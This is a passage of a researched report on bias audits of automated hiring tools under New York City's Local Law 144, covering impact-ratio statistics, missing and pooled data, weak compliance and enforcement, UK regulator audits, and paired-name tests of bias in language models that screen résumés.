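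Chance can also produce low ratios, so the 53% figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Suppose a tool treats seven racial groups identically, advancing half of each on average, and 40 people from each group apply. The highest group's rate, which is partly luck, becomes the benchmark, and the lowest group's ratio will typically be around 0.65. The law doesn't require a significance test, so readers have to do their own statistics to tell chance differences from real ones. The 96% figure is also a poor summary, because it gives a ratio for 17 applicants as much weight as a ratio for 17,000.

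### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. In several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could change the ratios.

Take one group. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to it, s the number of those whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate is lowest if all the unknown applicants belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one. So:

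s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the top group's rate gives the range for its impact ratio. Suppose the tool selected 200 of a group's 400 known applicants, another 100 applicants are of unknown race, and the top group's rate is 0.55.

- The audit reports a selection rate of 200 / 400 = 0.50 and an impact ratio of 0.50 / 0.55 = 0.91.
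- The lowest possible rate is 200 / 500 = 0.40, which gives a ratio of 0.73.
- The highest possible rate is 300 / 500 = 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.09.

A tool could therefore fail the four-fifths rule despite an apparent ratio of 0.91. The ratio of 1.09 would mean that this group is actually the most selected. Under the city's definition, its ratio would then be 1, and the ratio for the group that had appeared most selected would be 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92.

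Among the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70% had a lower bound under 0.8. That figure is close to a worst case, because the same unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind it is unlikely. When they instead assumed that unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example above, if the group made up 40% of known applicants, 40 of the 100 unknown people would belong to it, and the range would narrow to between 0.83 and 0.99. The 28% figure may be too low, since the research they reviewed suggests that people with missing data often differ from the rest.

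Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how the tool treated applicants of unknown race or sex, which the law doesn't require. Suppose the tool selected 50 of the 100 unknown applicants in the example. In the worst case for the group, all 50 who were rejected belong to it and none of the 50 who were selected do. The group's selection rate is therefore at least 200 / 450 = 0.44, and its ratio is at least 0.81 if the top group's rate stays at 0.55. A reader could then rule out a failure without anyone guessing an applicant's race.

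### Pooled data and invented data

An auditor must normally use historical data, which are records of real people the tool has assessed. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, these records can come from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of job. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed records of its own, however few. One that supplied records of 200 applicants to a pool of 100,000 would qualify, although those applicants would hardly affect the result. A pooled ratio can look fine even when many individual positions fail, as happened in the pymetrics records.

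The published audits rarely show how much of their data was pooled across jobs or employers. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of them. They also found what they call silent duplicates, identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all conducted by DCI Consulting Group, seem to include figures from the same underlying analyses. The rules permit pooling, and it is a plausible cause of the duplicates, though the researchers could not confirm it. A Pfizer applicant who reads such an audit may be seeing results mostly for people who applied to other employers.

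If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data from another source. The department has set no threshold for significance and no requirements for test data, except that the summary must explain where the data came from. The department also allows test data when an employer does not collect applicants' race and sex. This creates an awkward incentive not to collect that information, because doing so can leave an employer with less choice over which data the audit uses.

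Historical data was used in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which the rest used. One auditor gave made-up applicants scores from a random-number function. Random scores produce roughly equal rates for every group regardless of how the real tool behaves, so that audit measured nothing about the tool. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

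### What auditors say about their work

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts in the second half of 2023, when the first audits were coming out. Getting data was a common difficulty. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often has the records and may not want to release them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversarial party in the process. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers had kept them from getting data they needed.

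The auditors also had a lot of freedom in how they used the data they did get. One said that, in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would never do so. Some practices they described break the city's rules. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex, but interviewees said that people still guessed both from applicants' names. In one case, a client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is divided that way, which makes any impact ratio by sex calculated from that data meaningless.

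Interviewees disagreed about which auditors count as independent. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the city does not approve auditors, and Groves and colleagues heard that some employers had the audit done by another of their own departments, which they considered independent enough. Many of the auditors already had a relationship with their clients, and several also sold them advice. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some interviewees thought advice and auditing should be separate for hiring tools too. Others argued that working closely with a client improved the client's data and therefore the audit.

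Two interviewees said that advisory work paid better than helping with the audit alone. This adds to an auditor's usual incentive to please clients, and Local Law 144 does nothing to offset it. The interviews do not show that any auditor softened a result for this reason, and some describe auditors who pressed reluctant clients and vendors hard.

### Routes to a clean audit

Discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, means choosing data or models because they produce good fairness figures. The term comes from p-hacking, which means running many statistical tests and reporting only those that succeed. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) demonstrates how d-hacking can occur.

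Choosing among models is the hardest version for an outsider to detect. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) shows that retraining a model on different samples of data often changes its disparate impact much more than its accuracy. A vendor can use this to find a tool that is fairer and equally accurate. But a vendor that judges many candidate models on the same bias group, as pymetrics did, risks misleading itself or others. If 20 models would all have an impact ratio of 0.75 on future applicants, their ratios on the audit data will still vary by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of the 20 will typically score about 0.84, and a vendor that submits that one passes the four-fifths rule without having reduced discrimination. Testing the chosen model on new applicants would expose the problem.

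*Fairness Hacking* (2023) demonstrates a related trick on real datasets, which is to calculate many fairness metrics and report only the favourable ones. Local Law 144 partly prevents this, since every auditor must publish the impact ratio. Other routes are still open, and the evidence that anyone has taken them varies:

| Route | Evidence from New York |
|---|---|
| Using test data with no link to real applicants | Found in published audits |
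| Publishing results that may come mostly from other employers | Probable in several published audits |
| Using a benchmark other than the most selected group | Found: 54% of audits had a ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out |
| Guessing applicants' race or sex | Practitioners described it; the rules forbid it |
| Using an in-house auditor | Practitioners described it |
| Picking favourable records or dates | Possible; an auditor said it would be easy |
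| Testing many models and submitting the best-looking one | Possible; no known case |
| Approaching several auditors and publishing the kindest result | Possible; no known case |

Where researchers found these practices, they did not show that anyone meant to deceive. A small employer may use test data because it has few applicants. The unusual benchmarks came mostly from the way DCI Consulting Group aggregated results, which it described in its reports. There is also a little evidence that employers don't shop around for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports from 2023 that were followed by another in 2024, almost always from the same auditor, though this wouldn't reveal an employer that tried several auditors before publishing its first audit. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before, which the rules allow, though it defeats much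 of the purpose of a yearly audit.

An employer can also avoid an audit altogether by deciding that the law does not cover its tool.

### The auditors' case for a narrow metric

Many auditors still want a narrow, standard test. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for BABL AI, a firm that audits tools under the law, argue that an auditor should check a tool against a fixed, public list of criteria. Financial auditors check accounts against accounting standards in much the same way. Readers then know what the auditor tested and can compare results. Fixed criteria also make audits cheap enough to repeat, which matters to an organisation that relies on dozens or hundreds of algorithms.

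The impact ratio suits this approach because it requires only each applicant's group and outcome. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that an auditor can calculate it without "true labels", the record of who would have done the job well. Employers seldom have this record for the people they rejected. Several auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also thought a mandatory standard metric was important, though one added that it must fit its purpose.

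Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits only because nearly all of them reported the same ratio. Selective reporting would also have been much easier if each auditor had chosen its own measure of fairness.

Lam and colleagues do not think the ratio is sufficient, however. Of the 14 criteria they use for the New York law, eight concern the disparate impact analysis. The other six require the organisation to have made someone accountable for bias and assessed the tool's risks. None of the 14 sets a minimum impact ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 could meet them all. A pass therefore means that the organisation did the required analysis properly, but a jobseeker would probably take it to mean that the tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues criticise an auditor, which their references identify as BABL AI, for declaring that tools had passed even when demographic data were missing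 for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool on any point.

A standard formula would be more useful if the city also set standards for the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some audits were not from New York, based on the population figures, and they would limit auditors to data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. They also want regulators to choose a small share of audited tools at random, run each one alongside its developers and auditor, and check whether the submitted data match the system in use. Both work at Eticas.ai, which sells audit software and might gain from stricter rules, but their proposal directly addresses invented scores and hand-picked records, which a better formula would not catch.

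## Who complied with New York City's audit law, and who checked

An employer needs a bias audit under Local Law 144 only if its software counts as an automated employment decision tool, and the employer decides whether it does. Researchers looked for audits from 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but outsiders cannot tell which, and the city department that enforces the law has made little effort to find out.

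### How human judgement removes the duty to audit

The definition in New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rule limits that phrase to three situations:

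- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer considers several criteria, and the output is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set".
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer that uses a score in any other way appears to need no audit, as Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) noted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* soon after the city adopted the rule. While the city was still drafting it, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the proposed test was narrower than the Council's own definition (CDT, 2022). That draft at least covered employers that used a tool to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The final rule leaves out "modify", so a score that only modifies a recruiter's opinion does not trigger an audit unless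 it also outweighs every other criterion.

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job, scores the résumés with software, and interviews the 50 applicants with the highest scores. The employer relies on the software alone to choose whom to interview, so it needs an audit.

Employer B gives each applicant up to 100 points: 35 for having the required degree, 35 for two years' experience and up to 30 for the software's score. The score has the lowest weight of the three, so B can claim that it owes no audit. But suppose 300 applicants have both the degree and the experience, and B interviews 50 people. Those 300 all get 70 points before the software's score is added, and nobody else can get more than 65 in total, so the software's score alone determines which 50 of the 300 get an interview. B's recruiters may then read those 50 files carefully, and B could also cite this as human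 judgement. That doesn't help the 250 qualified people whom the software ranked too low.

The rule does not specify how to measure a criterion's weight. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that a jobseeker could encounter the same vendor's tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one.

There is a good argument that B does need an audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) confirms in its FAQ that the law covers screening at any stage. *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black's September 2023 article for Cybersecurity Law Report, reports a similar argument from K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine. If a tool cuts hundreds of résumés to 30 and people review only those, Halm said, the employer has arguably relied solely on the tool to reject the rest. But the city has not said how many applicants a tool may reject before the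 employer counts as relying solely on it, and many employers have taken the more convenient view that they don't need an audit.

Paul White, who audits employers' hiring at the firm Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several clients had set their audits aside once the city published the final rule, saying that people were involved enough in their decisions. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer, said many companies were reasonably arguing that their tools helped them handle more applications without outweighing other factors. Kumarasamy acknowledged that recruiters often don't look at the lowest-ranked applications.

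The exemption has a sensible purpose. A tool probably does less damage if recruiters give it little weight, and Wright and colleagues accept that the exemption may encourage employers to rely on tools less. But an employer can qualify by describing its process in the right way, since it doesn't have to send the city its reasoning or show how often its recruiters depart from the scores. Nominal review should not qualify, because a recruiter who approves nearly every recommendation is in effect relying on the tool alone. Yet an employer with nominal review can skip the audit as easily as one with meaningful review, even though its applicants need the audit more.

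Wright and colleagues would instead apply the law to any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of jobseekers, no matter how the employer says it uses the result. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision from October 2027. That test is probably broader than New York's, but it still depends on how the employer uses the tool. Connecticut will also require notices but not audits.

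Other tools fall outside New York's law for technical reasons. The law covers a tool only if a computer identifies at least some of the inputs or decides how much they matter, which excludes a simple form with knockout questions written by a person. A tool that searches a résumé database for people to invite is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied. It is less clear whether the law covers LLM decision aids. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to score a résumé, the score seems to be covered, but a written summary with no rating may not be, even though a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could do as much harm as a low score.

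### The search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a jobseeker would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

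Of the 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool. Only 11 had posted both. The results were similar for the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, of which 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices.

The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. But the researchers had added employers whose audits they already knew about to the list before drawing the sample, so the 5% is probably higher than the share among similar employers in general. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and shops or warehouses may differ.

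It would be easy to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, but the study does not support that. Wright and colleagues use the term null compliance for the state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach or a lawful decision that the law does not apply. The term describes what the public knows, so it doesn't imply that an employer is in some third state between obeying the law and breaking it. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. Applying the city's rule to each of them gives very different answers:

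| Possible reason | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an automated tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It uses a covered tool but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It has an audit of a covered tool but keeps it private | Yes |
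| It posted the documents where the students could not find them | Possibly, since the rule requires clear and conspicuous posting |

Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many employers use covered tools, and no public list exists. Employers' replies helped little. Only 26 employers replied, of which 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Employers with something to hide may have been less likely to reply.

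There is some evidence that employers have kept unfavourable audits private. *Auditing Work* reports auditors' accounts of clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down its audit before their study began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

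Withholding an audit can make financial sense. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. The published audits could therefore be better than average, but the researchers cannot prove this because nobody can count the audits that employers have kept private.

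Some employers did more than they thought the law required. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. They apparently believed this exempted them, but the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other criterion.

Even published documents were hard to find. In the many searches that failed, the students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice or 19 looking for an audit. When students thought they had found an audit, they were right only 31% of the time. They often mistook a diversity report, a privacy notice or a financial audit for one. A jobseeker applying to dozens of employers is unlikely to search this hard.

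### A complaint system that lost most test complaints

The city has powers that researchers lack, so it could have found out why audits were missing. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how well DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the system was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

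DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To see why, the state's auditors called the city's 311 hotline and tried to complain about automated hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote the paper, work at DCI Consulting, which has carried out many of the published audits. The hotline's records did not identify most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the city could not have used those records to count how many people had tried to complain.

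Applicants rarely know enough to complain, a larger problem that better call handling would not solve. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asks them for the name and type of the tool, the notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. If an employer secretly uses an unaudited tool, its applicants have no notice and no way to learn the tool's name. Even a published audit may not help, because the law does not require employers to name the tool. A system that depends on complaints is therefore least likely to catch employers that disclose nothing.

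DCWP also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential violations, though a company could account for more than one. These concerned the quality and independence of the companies' audits, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither when deciding whether there were violations.

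The choice of companies matters at least as much as the gap between one and 17. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and all 32 companies came from those lists. The department had therefore reviewed only employers that had already made some effort to comply, and its review could not show whether companies that had posted nothing were using covered tools without an audit.

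DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence among employers without published audits. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it did and that the department rarely used that power.

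The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate, which could help it test employers' claims that their recruiters make the decisions. But it declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The changes should therefore improve how DCWP handles complaints, but most employers remain unlikely to face one.

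### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive in other areas. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists enforcement results up to April, including a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment with $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged jobseekers illegal fees. The list contains no action under Local Law 144.

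No fine under the law appears to have become public by late 2026. The Comptroller described enforcement actions up to mid-2025 as rare and found that DCWP had not checked whether employers had fixed the problems. In August 2026, DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to complain but listed no enforcement actions. That month, Cunningham and Witt still described tighter enforcement as something that could happen if DCWP carried out the recommendations. DCWP may have warned employers or settled cases privately, but private action would do little to deter other employers.

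The rule seems not to have changed. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official record of the rule, showed no amendment as of July 2026, so the three-part test for human discretion is still the one that took effect in July 2023.

### The UK regulator's audits of vendors

From August 2023 to May 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead audited companies that develop or supply AI for finding, screening and selecting applicants. According to ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), staff read the companies' policies, interviewed their privacy and technical employees, and examined design documents and system specifications.

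This access let the ICO find problems that an impact ratio would be unlikely to reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from only a name, and often without the candidates' knowledge. The ICO judged these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some vendors had not properly tested their tools' accuracy, and some had tried to pass all legal responsibility to recruiters.

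The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. After the first round, the ICO went back to some companies with significant outstanding risks or breaches and reviewed evidence of their progress. This is more follow-up than the Comptroller found in New York, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the companies carried out the recommendations or whether applicants fared better.

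The ICO's approach has other limits. The audits were voluntary, so vendors with serious problems could have declined. The auditors relied on documents and interviews and did not report running the tools on applicants' data themselves. The audits excluded generative AI, so the findings don't cover LLM decision aids. Each company received its own report, but the public report combines the findings, so a jobseeker in London cannot look up the results for a particular tool, whereas a jobseeker in New York sometimes can.

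The ICO later spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, about how they hired. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. It also found that employers whose staff did review decisions needed to do so consistently for every candidate at the same stage.

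The ICO, the British regulator, asked for details from employers willing to discuss their methods and found that human involvement was often too weak to count. British law has a different test for human involvement, and the ICO stressed that this work was "not an audit or investigation". The finding is still a reason to be sceptical when employers in New York say that their recruiters make the decisions. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO said it had ordered some employers to fix their practices and that 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

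### Whether the New York law changed hiring

No available evidence shows that Local Law 144 has made hiring in New York fairer or less fair. Wright and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers could not measure its effect on discrimination, and the main obstacles remain. The city has no central collection of audits, which makes a tool's results hard to follow over time. If the average published impact ratio rose from one year to the next, it could be because tools had improved or because employers with bad results had stopped publishing.

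There is a little evidence that the law has changed employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs. Kumarasamy told Fleischer-Black that other companies had discussed doing the same internally, but Kumarasamy did not know whether they had gone ahead. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them.

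But an employer that drops a tool must sort applications some other way, and the people who take over may discriminate more than the software did. The law doesn't require figures on how applicants fare without the tool, so a jobseeker who reads an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether human recruiters would do better or worse.

A field experiment could provide much better evidence. Researchers could send matched fictitious applications, with names that suggest different races, to the same companies' jobs inside and outside New York City. If the racial gap in replies had narrowed more in the city than elsewhere since July 2023, the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers would also need comparable data from before the law took effect. The large experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which ended in 2021, might supply it if it included enough jobs in the city. Nobody appears to have done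 such a study.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including how the city hires them. The law does not cover private employers and sets no deadline for completing the study.

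## Testing language models that screen résumés

Researchers studying New York's law had to work with whatever employers chose to publish, because outsiders can rarely run a vendor's hiring tool. But anyone with an account can send a large language model a résumé, change the name at the top, send it again and compare the answers. Researchers have collected millions of such answers, and the results conflict. Some models favour White and male names, others favour Black and female ones, and the newest models tested show almost no preference when the instructions are short.

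### How a paired test works

The method comes from field experiments on human employers, in which economists send out fictitious applications that differ in a signal of race or sex and count the replies. In a well-known one from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. A paired test puts a model in the employer's place. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one on 14 models in these steps:

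1. They took about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and gave the model each one's firm, job title, location and date.
2. For each advert they wrote a candidate profile with an education, a job history and an age.
3. They copied the profile and changed only the name, so that one version had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
4. They sent the two versions in separate requests. The prompt told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how much answers vary at random, to zero.
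5. They did this with four pairs per advert, 24,024 pairs in all, and compared the answers.

Only pairs with different answers show any effect of the name. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023 and the oldest in the study, gave different answers for 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 of them it accepted the candidate with the White name and rejected the one with the Black name, and in 443 it did the opposite. Its acceptance rate was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, higher for White names. If names had no effect, the 1,396 pairs would almost always split more evenly than this. The gap is about as large as the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers.

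### Results that conflict

Some early work tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. A search tool can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. Wilson and Caliskan tested three such models in 2024. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black men's names did worst in this kind of search.

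Chatbot-style models soon gave the opposite result. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models to rate the candidate from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones.

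GPT-3.5 was among those eight models and followed the same pattern, although Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White and male names. The two teams probably used different versions of it. They also gave it different tasks. One team supplied a full résumé and an interview transcript and asked for a rating, while the other supplied a short profile and asked for one word. A statement such as "GPT-3.5 is biased against Black applicants" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

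Nine of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear racial gap. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers suggest that developers' safety training first reversed the bias that models had picked up from human writing and later moved them towards neutrality. That is plausible for OpenAI's models, whose racial gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 in favour of Black names in 2024 and roughly zero in 2026. But the study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

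Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, also found a small bias against White men. They gave four models invented candidates under six types of name and asked for a decision and a score out of 100. Wherever a difference in hiring scores remained significant after statistical correction, White men's names scored lowest. The effect was at most about a third of the typical random variation (the standard deviation) between requests.

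*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) appears to cover the most recent models in any published test of this kind. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The study combined 12 invented résumés with 40 names and asked the models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four candidates. It used the same method for loans and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect of race or sex after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, résumés with Black names scored 0.05 points higher than those with White names, and the models shortlisted the two groups at almost the same rate. Any penalty for Black candidates in the rankings was probably smaller than about a twentieth of a place.

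This is good evidence that names have little effect on these models' output when the instruction is short and plain. It is much weaker evidence about how the models behave inside an employer's own system, because earlier models also looked fair under short instructions but not when researchers added detail.

### Why the set-up changes the result

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on about 110 real résumés from IT workers. They found almost no racial gap with a simple prompt that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then kept that instruction and added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details and a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points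 more often than White candidates with the same résumé.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and every gap favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, which the researchers suspected was responsible, did not remove the gap, so the cause is still unclear.

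Their prompts left out a detailed job description, which most recruiters would include. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of hiring models in an Indian context, found little or no average difference between groups when the models had a clear description to match against. Even so, one model gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under a Hispanic man's name and 85 under a South Asian woman's. Adding context may therefore increase or reduce bias, depending on what is added. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the company-details test on the models that Vohra and Ravikiran used, which nobody appears to have done.

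Results also depend on which signal a test uses to indicate race or gender. A name is a weak signal, and it also suggests social class. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names with other signals, such as dialect and explicit statements. In 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, a test that used only one signal disagreed with the majority of signals about which group did better.

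Keita and colleagues used much fuller signals of gender. They took 2,484 résumés and added a name, a title, pronouns, affiliations and stereotypical descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models then estimated each candidate's salary, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role.

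To measure how much of the gap came from the name, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also paired male names with female wording and female names with male wording. For DeepSeek in the ordinary recruiter's role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.5% and male wording raised it by 1.0%, which together account for the full gap of 2.5%. For GPT-4o-mini, male wording raised the estimate by 1.0%, but a man's name had no significant effect. A test that changed only names would therefore have found no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini, even though the model would still give lower estimates to women who describe themselves in stereotypically female terms.

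These models were fairly old by November 2026, but the study shows why it matters which output an audit tests. A model can favour women when choosing whom to interview and still predict lower pay for them, perhaps because women earn less in the data it learned from. In 2024, Nghiem and colleagues found a similar contradiction in models that favoured some groups in hiring choices but penalised them in salaries.

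If a ranking test gives a model four identical résumés under different names and forbids ties, the model has to put someone first for no good reason and may simply pick whoever is listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore allowed ties. Even when the résumés differed in quality, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. That is roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex in the same rankings, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish which effect is larger. An employer can easily address the effect of list order by shuffling the list and asking again.

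Random variation can also look like bias. Suppose a model's scores for the same résumé vary from one request to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point, and names have no effect. Two scores will differ by 1.13 points on average. But the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each of six groups, will differ by 2.53 points on average, because there are more chances for an extreme value. An auditor who compares the second figure with the first will report a gap 2.25 times the size of the noise. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft and took a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity before correcting the error.

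### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use language models to write résumés that other language models screen. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives some applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés written before language models were widely used, had several models rewrite only the opening summary, and asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. The larger models chose their own much more often.

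The paper reports this preference as 67% to 82% after adjusting for measured features of writing quality. These figures are the chance of choosing the model's own text minus the chance of choosing the human text, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Models preferred their own summaries even in cases where human judges thought the human one was better. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries.

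The models in the main test saw only the two summaries, which probably exaggerates the effect, since a recruiter's system would also read the work history. Pagan and colleagues provide a more realistic estimate for applicants who all use AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the letters from 1 to 10. When these nine saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. Models' preference for their own letters ranged from 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

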